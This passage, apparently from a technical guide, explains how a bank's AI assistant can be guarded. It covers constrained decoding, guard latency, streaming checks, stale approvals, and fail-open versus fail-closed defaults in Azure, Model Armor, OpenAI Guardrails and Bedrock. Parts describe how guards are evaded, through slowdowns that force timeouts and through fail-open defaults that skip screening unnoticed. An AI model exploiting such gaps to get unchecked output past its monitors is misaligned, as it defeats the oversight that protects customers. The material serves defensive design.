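A violation counts as caught in the miss rate whenever the guard flags it, even if the customer has already read the reply. Chat assistants usually stream their replies, showing each word as the model writes it. The bank therefore has to choose between making customers wait for a verdict and showing them text that no guard has checked.

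| When the guard acts | What the customer has seen by then | What the bank can still do |
|---|---|---|
| As the model picks each token | Nothing in a forbidden form | Nothing needs undoing |
| On the complete reply, before release | Nothing | Replace the reply or have the model write another |
| On each piece, before release | The pieces that passed | Withhold the rest |
| On each piece, while the customer reads it | The violating text, up to the verdict | Stop the rest, and delete or correct what is on screen |
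| After release | The whole reply | Delete or correct it, contact the customer, stop later actions |

### Removing forbidden tokens as the model writes

Constrained generation prevents a model from writing certain outputs at all. Developers mostly use it when another program has to read the output, as the bank's payment system does with a refund request. The developer supplies a schema, or a grammar (a set of rules for which strings are well formed), and the software then repeats four steps for every token:

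1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them, a probability of coming next.
2. The software works out which tokens could still lead to an output that fits the schema.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1.
4. It picks one of the remaining tokens and adds it to the text.

Suppose the assistant is filling in the currency of a refund, and the schema allows only USD, EUR and GBP. The model gives USD a probability of 50%, "dollars" 30%, EUR 10%, GBP 5% and everything else 5%. Since "dollars" and the other tokens outside the schema can't appear, the three permitted probabilities are divided by their total, 65%. USD rises to 77%, EUR to 15% and GBP to 8%.

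If the software supports every part of the schema, a finished output therefore always fits it. An output cut off by a length limit may still be malformed.

The technique doesn't make the content right. A refund request for $80 fits the schema whether the bank owes the customer $80 or $8. The schema could cap the amount at $50, but a model about to write 80 would then have to write a smaller number, and the customer might get $50 with no error message. An ordinary guard would have blocked the $80 refund and sent it for approval.

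Constrained generation also solves the parsing problem with LLM judges, because the bank can restrict the judge to "No violation" or "Investment advice". But suppose the judge would otherwise have written "No idea without seeing the customer's question". After "No", the software permits only "violation", so the bank gets a well-formed verdict that allows the reply. Adding "Cannot tell" to the permitted answers makes this less likely.

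The bank could apply the same method to its chat replies by forbidding a thirteenth digit in any run of digits. That would block card numbers in their usual form, but it would also block 16-digit transaction numbers, and the model might still write the last digits of a card number as words. The method wouldn't work for investment advice, because there is no set of tokens to forbid.

### How long does a check take?

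Every other timing depends on how fast a separate guard returns its verdict. Chen timed guards on the Chinese legal and compliance questions described earlier, and Li and colleagues timed Jev and five LLM judges on short requests to an assistant. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports how long its guard takes on each new token of a reply.

| Guard | What it checked, and where it ran | Time per check |
|---|---|---|
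| Laya, a small decision model | One question, on a Huawei Ascend 910C chip | 21.5 ms (median) |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | One question, on an ordinary processor | 38.9 ms (mean) |
| *HaloGuard 2.0* | One more token of a reply, on an Nvidia H100 chip | 22.2 ms |
| Jev | One request, on TypeSafe's servers | 0.7 s (median) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | One request, through a relay service | 3.9 s (median) |
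| GPT-6 Astra | One request, through a relay service | 4.6 s (median) |
| GLM-5.2 | One request, through a relay service | 8.7 s (median) |
| GLM-5.3 | One request, through a relay service | 11.1 s (median) |
| GLM-5.1 | One request, through a relay service | 23.9 s (median) |

LLM judges are slow mainly because they have to write out their answers, though the relay service may also add some delay. Jev takes about 30 times as long as Laya, but its figure presumably includes network delay, so the two figures are a poor comparison of the models' own speeds.

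The word-frequency classifier takes longer than Laya, even though it is far simpler. Classification takes only 10.5 ms, and the rest of the time goes to splitting the Chinese text into words and comparing it with stored examples. A bank that wants a faster guard should time the whole process, because replacing the model may save very little time.

Rules are usually faster than any of these. Searching a 600-token reply for a card number normally takes well under a millisecond, and looking up an approval in a nearby database takes a few milliseconds. But a badly written pattern can be extremely slow on some inputs. For example, a pattern might match one or more groups of one or more digits, followed by the end of the text. There are 2^29 (about 537 million) ways to divide 30 digits into groups. If a letter follows the digits, some regular-expression software tries every division before reporting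 no match. The bank's pattern doesn't have this problem because it just looks for 13 to 19 digits.

Medians don't show slow cases like this one, so engineers often also report the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of checks finish. For Laya it is 23.4 ms, barely above the median. When the word-frequency classifier also retrieves similar past cases as evidence, its mean is 85 ms and its 95th percentile is 164 ms. Response times for hosted services tend to vary more because requests have to queue and cross a network, so the bank shouldn't assume that Jev always answers in about 0.7 seconds.

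Slow cases matter more when the guard checks a reply in pieces. If each check independently has a 5% chance of being slow, a reply checked in ten pieces has a 40% chance of at least one slow check.

A low time per item can also mislead. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports 0.37 ms per token when its guard monitors 64 replies at once. That figure is the 23.7 ms each step takes, divided by 64. It helps the bank work out how much hardware it needs, but every customer still waits the full 23.7 ms for each step. At that pace the guard can score about 42 tokens per second in each reply, so it would fall behind an assistant that writes 60 per second unless it scored two tokens per step.

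### Holding back the reply, or a piece of it

Suppose the assistant writes a 600-token reply at 60 tokens a second, and the bank checks it with a guard that takes 0.7 seconds each time it runs.

If the guard checks the complete reply before release, the customer sees the first word after 10.7 seconds. Without a guard, she would see it almost immediately. Wang and colleagues measure a guard's "extra delay" as the response time with the guard minus the response time without it. That difference is only 0.7 seconds, because the reply finishes at 10.7 seconds instead of 10. It doesn't count the other ten seconds that the customer spends looking at an empty chat window. The wait lets the guard read the whole reply, so the bank can replace a bad one before anyone sees it.

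The bank could instead divide the reply into ten pieces of 60 tokens and release each piece once it passes the check. The first piece is complete at 1 second and appears at 1.7 seconds. The model keeps writing during each check, so another piece appears every second. The last one appears at 10.7 seconds. If the model had to pause for each check, the reply would take 17 seconds.

A third option is to show every word immediately and check the pieces in the background. Suppose a piece gives investment advice from its first word. The customer has seen all 60 tokens by the time the piece is complete and the guard receives it, and the model adds another 42 during the 0.7-second check. She can therefore see up to about 102 tokens of the violation, or roughly 75 words, before the reply stops. If the violation becomes clear only in a later piece, she will have seen more.

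Cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI can either hold text in a buffer until a filter has checked it, or release it immediately and filter it asynchronously, in the background.

A slower guard makes background checking much less useful. GPT-6 Astra takes a median of 4.6 seconds, so the customer could see 336 tokens of a violation before the verdict arrived. GLM-5.1, at 23.9 seconds, would return its first verdict about 15 seconds after the whole reply had appeared.

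Smaller pieces reduce both the wait and the exposure. With pieces of 10 tokens, the customer sees the first checked words after about 0.9 seconds. If the bank releases pieces while it checks them, she can see about 52 tokens of a violation. But the guard must make 60 checks. If it rereads the reply so far each time, it reads 18,300 tokens in total, compared with 3,300 for ten pieces and 600 for a single check.

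*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared these arrangements by simulation. It replayed replies that averaged 160 tokens in 16 short pieces, with a guard that took 36 ms per check. Checking only the complete reply added 36 ms, while pausing the model after every piece added 576 ms. When the model wrote each piece while the guard checked the one before, the delay was also 36 ms at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second, because writing ten tokens then takes at least 62.5 ms, longer than a check. At 320 tokens a second the guard fell behind, and the delay rose to 102.5 ms. The simulation seems to give every check the same duration, so real delays would vary more.

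A guard can also check every token separately. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) compares the guard's time per verdict with the model's time per token. If the guard is faster, its verdict arrives before the next token would appear, but if it is slower, the customer receives the text at the guard's pace. In the paper's measurements, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 generated a token every 9.8 ms and the 70-billion-parameter version every 99.2 ms. A guard that needs 22 ms per token could keep up with the larger model but not the smaller one.

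The card-number rule is much easier to run on a streaming reply than a check for investment advice. If the rule checked each piece separately, it would miss a number split across two pieces, so the guard can hold back any run of digits at the end of the text until the run finishes. A card number has at most 19 digits, so the customer rarely waits more than a fraction of a second, and the verdict is the same as it would be for the complete reply. A short delay isn't enough to give the same assurance for investment advice, because advice has no maximum length and the last sentence of a reply can change what the first one meant.

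### What can a classifier tell from half a reply?

A reply that begins "With $8,000 in savings, you should" could continue "check that deposit insurance covers all of it" or "move it into our equity fund". A guard that stops the reply at "should" will block some useful answers that would have stayed within the policy, and one that waits will stop some bad replies only after the customer has read the bad part. *HaloGuard 2.0* treats these as two errors that exist only with streaming.

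Like other classifiers built on language models, a streaming classifier turns the text into a list of numbers and then into a score. It updates the list as it reads each token, so it can score every token without starting over.

Training such a classifier is difficult because most training data has one label per reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes guards that Anthropic built against requests for help with weapons, explains the problem using two replies that share the same harmless opening, where only one becomes harmful later. Ordinary training treats every token of the harmful reply as harmful, so it pushes the score for the shared opening towards 0.5.

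The solution gives each token a weight that grows with its harm score. It therefore barely penalizes low scores on a harmless opening, even when the reply later turns harmful, but heavily penalizes a high score anywhere in a harmless reply. This suits streaming, because a single flag blocks everything that follows.

Qwen3Guard, the same family of models as the Qwen Guard that Harsh and colleagues tested, has a separate streaming version. Its developers tried to find the exact token at which each reply in the training data became unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes the method:

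1. Cut the reply after each token and have several language models continue it from there.
2. Judge each finished continuation with the version of Qwen3Guard that reads complete replies. The cut passes this test if at least 85% of the continuations are unsafe or controversial.
3. Ask a large language model whether the text before the cut is already unsafe on its own.

The first token that passes both tests marks the start of the violation, and every later token gets the same label. The last step is needed because some models will continue a harmful answer from almost any opening, so without it the guard would learn to flag openings such as "Sure, you would first need".

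Scores can vary sharply from one token to the next, so developers often smooth them. In training, Cunningham and colleagues average the classifier's raw scores over 16 tokens. Suppose fifteen tokens have a raw score of −3 and one has a score of 8. The token with the score of 8 would give a harm score of 0.9997 on its own, but the average is −2.3, which gives a harm score of 0.09. Smoothing also delays correct verdicts. If the raw scores jump from −3 to 3 when the harm begins, the average doesn't rise above zero until the ninth harmful token. At 60 tokens a second, the delay is 0.15 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds for a call to Jev.

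Anthropic also uses a linear probe, a classifier that reads numbers the assistant's model already computes as it writes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against roughly 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe's verdict therefore arrives almost as soon as the token does. A bank can build a probe only if it runs the assistant's model itself, because providers don't normally give customers access to those internal numbers.

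### How much accuracy does an early verdict cost?

The best comparison is between guards from the same family, the two versions of Qwen3Guard. *HaloGuard 2.0* lists published F1 scores for both on six sets of replies. F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct.

| Size of Qwen3Guard | F1, complete reply | F1, streaming |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 81.3 | 78.8 |
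| 4 billion parameters | 83.6 | 81.0 |
| 8 billion parameters | 83.6 | 80.4 |

Streaming lowers the score by two to three points here. The 0.8-billion-parameter guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* also streams and scores 83.6, which suggests that better training can close the gap. However, its developers designed part of the training data around errors an earlier version made on these six sets, so the score probably overstates its performance.

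Guards built for complete replies can do badly on unfinished ones. In the *SentGuard* tests, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard for complete replies had an F1 of 95.3 on the finished replies in StreamSafe, a dataset Yu and colleagues made for streaming guards. When it checked the same kind of replies sentence by sentence, it flagged 45% of the safe ones at some point. A safe reply with ten sentences gives the guard ten chances to raise a false alarm, and one is enough to cut the reply off. The bank therefore can't expect a classifier it tested on complete replies to have the same false-alarm rate on unfinished ones.

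Yu and colleagues trained a guard on both partial and complete replies. On StreamSafe, the guard flagged 55% of the unsafe replies within one sentence, 90% within two and 96% within four. Across five datasets, it flagged 90.5% within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of the safe replies at some point.

A guard may flag a reply early because of the user's question rather than anything in the reply. In the first training set for *HaloGuard 2.0*, 98% of the unsafe replies were harmful from their first token, so a guard could do well by judging only the question, and this one largely did. When tested on pairs of replies to the same question, one safe and one unsafe, it classified both correctly in only 13.9% of the pairs, so the developers had to train it further on more than 100,000 new replies, about half of them safe. A guard that judged only the question would score very well on early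 detection, but it would also cut off an assistant that was declining to give advice.

Most accuracy figures for streaming guards don't measure how much of an unsafe reply the user sees before the guard flags it. *HaloGuard 2.0* counts an unsafe reply as caught if the guard flags any token, including the last. Cunningham and colleagues likewise count an attack as blocked if the classifier flags it at any point, and they note that this may understate how often attacks succeed. If the flag comes late, an attacker who wants instructions may already have most of them. A bank testing a streaming guard should record how many tokens of each violation reached the screen, as well as whether the guard flagged it.

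### Checking after release

Once the customer has the whole reply, a verdict can only limit what happens next. If the assistant has told her to move her savings into the equity fund, the bank can delete the message, send a correction and hold her order for the fund until an employee has called her. If the reply contained another customer's card number, the bank can cancel the card, but it can't make her forget the number. Nor can it take back a reply sent by email or spoken over the phone.

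Late checks are still useful for finding what the faster guard missed. Nobody is waiting for them, so the bank can run the most accurate guard it can afford, even one that takes 24 seconds, on a sample of each day's replies.

A late check on an action is acceptable only if the bank can reverse the action. The bank can probably recover an $80 refund to a customer's own account, but not a transfer that the recipient has already withdrawn in cash.

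### When a correct approval goes out of date

Checking an action before it runs doesn't fully solve the timing problem, because the facts behind the verdict can change during the check. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) studied this in five simulated systems that adjust themselves, including a sensor network, an online marketplace that repairs its own faults and a program that assigns jobs to servers.

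Each system had a fixed test for whether an action was admissible. In the sensor network, for example, an action was admissible only if the network was losing no more than 10% of its data packets. The researchers applied the test to each action when it was proposed, and again under the conditions eight simulator steps later. Between 5.3% and 48.4% of the verdicts changed in either direction, depending on the system. Of the approvals that had been correct at first, 3.4% to 24.7% were wrong eight steps later.

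A step has no fixed length, so the delay in seconds depends on how often a system updates. In a system that updates every quarter of a second, eight steps take two seconds. In the same system, a check by Jev would take three steps at its median speed, and a check by GPT-6 Astra would take 19.

A faster guard helps in some systems but not in others. In the marketplace, 32.7% of verdicts changed after eight steps and 16.5% after one. In the sensor network and one other system, nearly half changed after one step, so a guard would have to be almost instantaneous to help.

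Shraga and colleagues also tested a way to give each approval an expiry date. The program divides the distance from the limit by the average size of recent changes:

steps until expiry = distance from the limit / average recent change per step

If 6% of packets are being lost, the limit is 10% and the loss rate has been changing by one percentage point per step, the approval lasts four steps. An approval that arrives after eight steps has expired, so the system does something else instead. Using these expiry times reduced the share of correct approvals that became wrong before use to between 0% and 1.8%. The expiry time is only an estimate, because a sudden change can make an approval wrong before it expires.

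A program could get the same result by rejecting nearly everything, so the researchers checked whether performance suffered in the sensor network. The average performance score stayed at −960 with the calculated expiry dates, but fell to −1,200 when every approval had the same age limit. They didn't make this comparison in the other four systems.

In these experiments the approvals came from the fixed test, not a language model. In a separate experiment in the sensor network, 11.5% to 36.8% of the approvals from four LLM judges were wrong eight steps later, but some had been wrong from the start. The study is good evidence that approvals can expire quickly, but its percentages come from simulators and don't measure how often this would happen at a bank.

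Rule-based verdicts can go out of date in the same way. A running total for each customer normally stops the assistant from paying $80 as two refunds of $40. But if the assistant proposes both refunds at almost the same moment, the guard may check each against a total of $0 and allow both. The customer then gets $80, even though each verdict was correct when the guard returned it.

The usual remedy is to make the check and the payment a single database operation, so that the second check can't start until the total includes the first refund. That is practical when the check takes a few milliseconds, but the bank can't lock a customer's account for 4.6 seconds every time an LLM judge reads a request. Instead, it can run the slow check first and have code recheck anything that may have changed, such as the running total, immediately before paying. The code should also confirm that the refund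 request hasn't changed since the guard approved it, because an approval for an $80 refund shouldn't cover one for $800.

Shraga and colleagues recommend that every approval record what the guard checked, when it observed the facts, when the approval expires or needs a new check, and what the system should do if the approval has expired. For a refund, the bank can keep the money until someone looks at the case, but a sensor network that is losing packets may get worse while it waits, so doing nothing isn't automatically safe.

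## What happens when the guard itself fails?

Sometimes a guard gives no usable verdict, because its server is down or the program that called it can't interpret its answer. The bank's software must then either withhold the model's reply, which is called failing closed, or release it unchecked, which is called failing open.

Security engineers have long preferred systems that fail closed. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight design principles for protecting information in computers. One of them, fail-safe defaults, says that a system should refuse access unless it finds a reason to grant it. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

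Their main argument was that designers overlook some cases in any large system, and refusal is the safer default for those. Mistakes are also easier to find in a system that refuses by default, because a bug in code that grants permission tends to refuse someone who should have access, and that person complains. If the code instead looks for reasons to refuse, a bug tends to let something through, possibly without anyone noticing.

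Allowlists and blocklists differ in the same way. An allowlist for links might permit only the bank's own website, while a blocklist forbids known scam sites. A scam site registered this morning is on neither list, so the allowlist stops the link and the blocklist lets it through. If an employee mistypes the bank's address in the allowlist, customers will soon complain about missing links. If the employee mistypes a scam site's address in the blocklist, nobody will complain until someone loses money.

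If the list's file fails to load and the software treats the list as empty, the allowlist blocks every link and the blocklist blocks none. The blocklist would still return "allow" for each link, so no error would appear. The bank's card-number rule and list of forbidden phrases are both blocklists, so they have this weakness.

### How a guard ends up without a verdict

Four kinds of failure leave the bank without a valid verdict. Rules are less prone to them than trained models, but they aren't immune.

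| Failure | How it happens with a trained model | Can it happen with a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The server is busy, or an LLM judge writes a very long answer | Yes, with a badly written pattern or a slow database |
| Service error | The provider has an outage, or the bank sends too many requests | Yes, if the rule looks something up; a plain pattern needs no outside service |
| Unparseable answer | An LLM judge writes a paragraph where the program expects one word | Rarely, because code returns its verdict in a fixed form, though a lookup can return damaged data |
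| Unknown label | An LLM judge answers "MAYBE" | Yes, if a database contains a status that the rule's author didn't plan for |

For example, the refund rule reads the approvals database, so it can't return a proper verdict while that database is down. It may also find a refund with the status "escalated" when the rule's author expected only "approved" or "rejected".

Whether such a failure ends open or closed often depends on a single line of code. A developer could write either of these:

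- Release the reply unless the verdict is "block".
- Release the reply only if the verdict is "allow".

The two lines do the same thing as long as the guard returns "allow" or "block". If the output is empty, garbled or "MAYBE", the first line releases the reply and the second withholds it. Qwen Guard's third label, "controversial", would cause the same problem in a program written to handle only "safe" and "unsafe". If the program blocked only "unsafe", it would release every text labelled "controversial" without anyone having decided that it should.

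### A guard that fails closed

*PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a guard that blocks in all four cases. Before a developer's prompt to a coding agent reaches the coding model, the guard checks it for passwords, personal data and confidential business information. An LLM judge reads each prompt along with a 106-line policy and must answer in JSON, a standard notation for structured data, with a decision of ALLOW, BLOCK or REVIEW.

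PolicyGuard's code handles failures as follows:

1. If no answer arrives within 10 seconds, it blocks the prompt. Developers can change this limit.
2. If the network fails, the service rejects the login or the service is unavailable, it blocks the prompt.
3. If the answer isn't valid JSON, or contains no decision that the code recognises, it blocks the prompt.
4. If the answer has a decision field with some other value in it, it blocks the prompt.

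Park and colleagues justify this on the grounds that a password can't be taken back once it reaches an outside model, while a blocked prompt only delays the developer.

The same handling works for outputs, because a timeout leaves a reply unchecked just as it does a prompt. But the bank's customer can't edit a withheld reply the way a developer can edit and resend a blocked prompt, so the bank has to show her something else. This should preferably be a fixed message, which needs no check because someone approved it in advance. The message should include the phone number for freezing a card, since some of the withheld replies will be urgent.

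If the guard fails halfway through a reply that the customer is already reading, failing closed can withhold only the rest.

Failing closed on every malformed answer can block many harmless prompts. In the main PolicyGuard test of 927 prompts, 93 of the judge's answers weren't valid JSON. According to the design, the code should have blocked all 93 prompts, but a fallback parser extracted decisions from the malformed answers instead. The reported false-alarm rate of 3% therefore depends on this fallback. If malformed answers were equally common for harmless and sensitive prompts, blocking all 93 prompts would have raised the false-alarm rate to about 13%.

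A fallback parser can mistake a refusal for approval. For example, one that only searches for the word ALLOW would find it in "I cannot ALLOW this". It is safer to prevent malformed answers by restricting the judge's output to a fixed set of answers or by choosing a different model. In the same test, Ministral 8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 returned valid JSON for every prompt, while Llama 3.1 8B did so for only 84.5% of them.

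The time limit involves a similar choice. Half of the judge's answers arrived within 0.7 seconds and 95% within 2.4 seconds, so few checks should reach PolicyGuard's 10-second limit. If the bank cut the limit to 2.4 seconds to shorten customers' waits, about 5% of checks would time out even when the judge was working normally. A guard that failed closed would withhold all of those replies, most of them harmless.

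### What common products do by default

PolicyGuard is a research design. Several widely used products do the opposite unless the customer changes something.

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service runs a content filter on prompts and replies. If the filter is down or too slow, "your request still completes without content filtering", according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* as of April 2026. Microsoft's *Content filtering* had almost the same wording in October 2024.

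When Azure's content filter fails, the response still arrives with the usual success code, 200. The only sign of the failure is an error entry in the filter results, with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for this entry. A bank that does so can make its own system fail closed, but its code must use the right field name. Microsoft's example of this failure called the field `content_filter_result` in 2024 and `content_filter_results` in 2026. Code that checks the wrong field finds no error and releases the reply. Azure can also return a result for each category of harm, so a more robust program would release a reply only when those results are present and clean.

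Google's filter, Model Armor, behaves differently in different Google products. When it protects Gemini models on Google's developer platform, it fails open. As of 2 October 2026, Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* says that the platform "skips the Model Armor sanitization step" when Model Armor is unreachable or has an internal error. The platform also skips the step in regions where Model Armor isn't available, and that could go on for months. In blocking mode, permission and quota errors still produce an error message. The request fails if Model Armor is available in a region but the customer's template for it doesn't exist there.

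Customers of Google's ready-made assistant for companies can choose whether it keeps working when the filter fails. If an administrator sets the assistant up through code and doesn't specify a mode, it uses FAIL_CLOSED, which blocks all interactions while the filter is down, according to Google Cloud's *Enable Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise* (August 2026). In the web console, an administrator who wants to block interactions must turn off a switch labelled "Allow user interactions during Model Armor processing failure". This suggests that the switch is on by default, in which case two administrators at the same company could get opposite defaults. Google doesn't count blocked queries as breaches of its service guarantee in either mode, so the customer bears any losses from failing closed.

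Model Armor also skips anything larger than 4 MB, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* from late 2025. No chat reply is that large, but a file an assistant produces could be.

When a guardrail in OpenAI's Guardrails library fails to run, the program using it continues by default and gets back `tripwire_triggered=False`, the same value as for a reply that passed. OpenAI calls this default "Fail-Safe Mode", which is confusing because it is the reverse of Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. OpenAI's *Quickstart* (February 2026) says that developers who want the library to fail closed have to switch on "Fail-Secure Mode", which raises an error instead. OpenAI's documentation from October 2025 describes the same default for the library's TypeScript version.

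OpenAI's example of a failure is an invalid model name. This is more worrying than an outage, which ends by itself. If a developer at the bank mistyped the name of the model behind the advice guard, the guard would be off until somebody noticed, and every reply would appear to have passed.

Amazon Bedrock has a separate guardrail check that the customer's program calls directly. AWS's *Using the API* (June 2026) lists the errors this check can return, including those for too many requests and a "temporarily unavailable" service, and advises retrying in both cases. Amazon leaves the choice of whether to fail open or closed to the bank's own code. A developer who never considered that choice has probably still made it through how the code handles errors. A bank that attaches its guardrail to the model call instead of using the separate check should test what happens when the guardrail is unavailable.

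Failing open is an understandable default for a company that sells access to models. Customers notice immediately when their requests fail, but they may never notice a skipped check. However, a bank that buys a filter to block certain replies could reasonably assume that the filter checks every reply before it goes out, and several of these defaults don't guarantee that.

### What an outage costs

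Suppose the bank's assistant now writes 10 million replies a day. The base rate is still 0.1%, so 10,000 of the replies violate the advice policy. The guard misses 10% of violations when it works, and it is down 0.1% of the time, or about 86 seconds a day. For now, assume that the outages are unrelated to what the replies contain.

During the outages the assistant writes 10,000 replies, of which 10 are violations and 9,990 are harmless. The guard checks the other 9,990,000 replies and misses 999 of the 9,990 violations among them.

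| | Violations released | Harmless replies withheld because of the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 999 + 10 = 1,009 | 0 |
| Fail closed | 999 | 9,990 |

Failing closed prevents 10 violations a day, about 1% of the total, but withholds 999 harmless replies for each violation it prevents. The bank could prevent as many violations by lowering the miss rate from 10% to 9.9%.

When the guard returns no verdict, the base rate of 0.1% is the best available estimate of the chance that a reply is a violation. At the earlier costs of $1 for a false alarm and $500 for a miss, withholding the reply saves money only if that chance is above about 0.2%. On these figures, the bank should fail open, sending replies unchecked. This costs $5,000 a day (10 × $500), while failing closed, which withholds every reply, costs $9,990 (9,990 × $1).

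The answer reverses if a violation costs more than $999. Leaking another customer's card number may well cost that much, and some improper refunds plausibly could. A bank should therefore probably decide separately for each guard whether it fails open or closed, instead of using one setting for the whole system.

### When failures aren't random

The case for failing open depends heavily on the assumption that violations are no more common among unchecked replies than among checked ones. They might be more common, for several reasons.

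Some failures depend on the content being checked. An LLM judge may refuse to discuss a threatening message and return no verdict. Long replies take longer to check and also have more room for violations. Suppose the guard fails on 20% of violating replies but only 0.08% of harmless ones. About 10,000 replies a day would go unchecked, as before, but 2,000 of them would be violations.

| | Failures at random | Failures concentrated on violations |
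|---|---|---|
| Unchecked violations | 10 | 2,000 |
| Unchecked harmless replies | 9,990 | 7,992 |
| Cost of failing open | $5,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Cost of failing closed | $9,990 | $7,992 |

The guard's overall uptime is the same in both columns. The bank can find out which column describes its situation by keeping the replies that got no verdict and having someone read a sample.

Failures can also cluster in time. AWS's *Quotas* warns that Amazon may reject a burst of requests to its guardrail check even if the customer is under the limit for that minute. A bank is likely to get such a burst when share prices fall sharply and thousands of customers ask what to do with their savings. The assistant may then give investment advice much more often than usual. If the base rate rose from 0.1% to 2% during the burst, 10,000 unchecked replies would contain 200 violations instead of 10.

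The limit itself could be a bigger problem than any burst. The default is 1,500 checks a minute, but 10 million replies a day average about 6,900 a minute. If the bank launched its assistant without arranging a higher limit and failed open on each rejected check, almost four in five replies would go out unchecked.

The most serious failures are the ones an attacker causes deliberately. A guard that fails open has a miss rate of 100% against an attacker who can make it fail at will, however well it did in testing. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) reported that attackers can slow down guards built on language models until no verdict arrives in time, and that a hard limit only turns the slowdown into an open or closed failure.

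Failing closed also has a drawback here, because an attacker who can't get a forbidden reply through may settle for shutting the assistant down for everyone. The bank can limit the damage by withholding only the reply whose check failed and by capping how much of the guard's capacity any one customer can use. Failing closed is still easier to defend when money is involved, because delaying a refund by an hour is only an annoyance, but the bank may be unable to recover a refund that the guard let through unchecked.

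### A valid verdict can still be wrong

Failing closed does not stop the 999 violations that the guard misses while it is working. When the classifier gives the sentence about the equity fund a low score, the bank's software receives a valid "allow" and releases the reply.

PolicyGuard fails closed on every error its designers listed, but it still allowed 13 of the 368 sensitive prompts in the main test. Five of the 13 referred to a password or key without containing it, as in "use the prod key from vault". Four contained confidential business information that wasn't labeled as confidential.

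A guard can also fail by returning wrong verdicts without raising an error. An update might make the classifier score everything near zero, or the blocklist file might load empty. To detect this, the bank can send the guard a test reply every minute that it should certainly block, and treat an "allow" as an outage. The bank can also count blocks. With the error rates used so far, including false alarms on 1% of permitted replies, the classifier would block about 76 replies a minute, so several minutes without a block would almost certainly mean that something was wrong.

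### Retrying, falling back and holding

If a check fails, the bank can delay the decision to release or withhold the output. It can retry the check, use a simpler guard for a while, or hold the output until a person has reviewed it.

Retrying takes the fewest resources of these options and works well for brief, random errors. If each check has an independent 0.1% chance of failing, two in a row fail only one time in a million, which leaves about 10 unchecked replies a day instead of 10,000. Retrying helps much less if the failures come in a single 86-second outage, because a second attempt one second later will usually fail too.

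Retries can also make an overload worse by sending the service more requests. AWS's *Troubleshooting Amazon Bedrock API Error Codes* recommends exponential backoff with random jitter. The program waits longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four, and adds a small random delay so that thousands of programs don't all retry at once. Three retries on that schedule add at least seven seconds, which is a long time for someone waiting for a chat reply but trivial when processing a refund.

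Retrying won't fix a malformed request or a missing permission, and AWS recommends retries only for overload, internal errors and temporary unavailability. The bank's program should also retry only when the guard has returned no verdict. If it treats "block" as an error and tries again, a borderline reply will get several chances to pass.

If the retries fail, the bank can use a stricter rule. For investment advice, the rule could block every reply that names one of the bank's funds or mentions savings, and release replies about opening hours or refund status. This rule would be too blunt for everyday use but may be fine for 86 seconds. Suppose it catches 8 of the 10 violations that get no verdict in a day of random failures, and also blocks 10% of the harmless replies.

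| Response to 10,000 unchecked replies | Violations released | Harmless replies withheld | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 10 | 0 | $5,000 |
| Fail closed | 0 | 9,990 | $9,990 |
| Stricter rule | 2 | 999 | $1,999 |

On these invented figures, the rule costs less than failing open or failing closed. It would cost more than failing open if it blocked more than about 40% of harmless replies, so the bank should test it on old replies before relying on it. The rule also has to run on the bank's own machines, because a fallback that depends on the same cloud service as the classifier will probably be down at the same time.

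Holding outputs for human review gives the most reliable verdicts if reviewers have time to read properly, but it doesn't scale to chat. At two minutes each, 10,000 replies would take 333 hours to review, and customers may no longer want an answer by then. Human review works much better for refunds. If 20 of the unchecked outputs are refund requests, one employee can review them in under an hour, and no money is sent until they are approved. The bank does need a rule for when the queue is full, such as telling customers that refunds will take a day longer. Otherwise, the employee will be under pressure to approve requests without reading them.

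Whichever option the bank chooses, it needs a record of which outputs the guard never checked. *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, by Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications, points out that a normal response from Google's platform doesn't prove that the screening ran, and recommends tracking skipped checks separately from clean verdicts. A bank that failed open can use this record to run the 10,000 replies through the guard once the guard is working again. With a miss rate of 10%, the guard should find about nine of the ten violations, and the bank can then contact the customers who received them.

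## What do rules and classifiers achieve together?

A rule can replace the classifier during an outage, but the bank can also run both on every reply. It then has to decide whether to block a reply when either guard flags it or only when both do.

Suppose the bank's list of forbidden phrases misses 30% of the replies that give investment advice and flags 0.5% of permitted replies. The classifier misses 10% and flags 1%, as before. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so the classifier is just as likely to miss a reply that the list missed as one that the list caught.

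If either guard can block, a violation gets through only when both miss it, which happens 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.1). The false-alarm rates roughly add, to 1.5%. If both guards must agree before the bank blocks anything, they catch 63% of violations (0.7 × 0.9) and miss 37%, but the false-alarm rate falls to 0.005% (0.5% of 1%).

| Arrangement | Violations missed, of 1,000 | Permitted replies blocked, of 999,000 | Share of blocks that are correct |
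|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list alone | 300 | 4,995 | 12% |
| Classifier alone | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Either can block | 30 | 14,935 | 6% |
| Both must agree | 370 | 50 | 93% |

These figures can change a lot if the guards' misses are not independent. Suppose the phrase list also misses every violation that the classifier misses. If either guard can block an output, the miss rate is still 10%, and the list adds only false alarms. If both guards must flag an output before it is blocked, the overlap lowers the miss rate from 37% to 30%.

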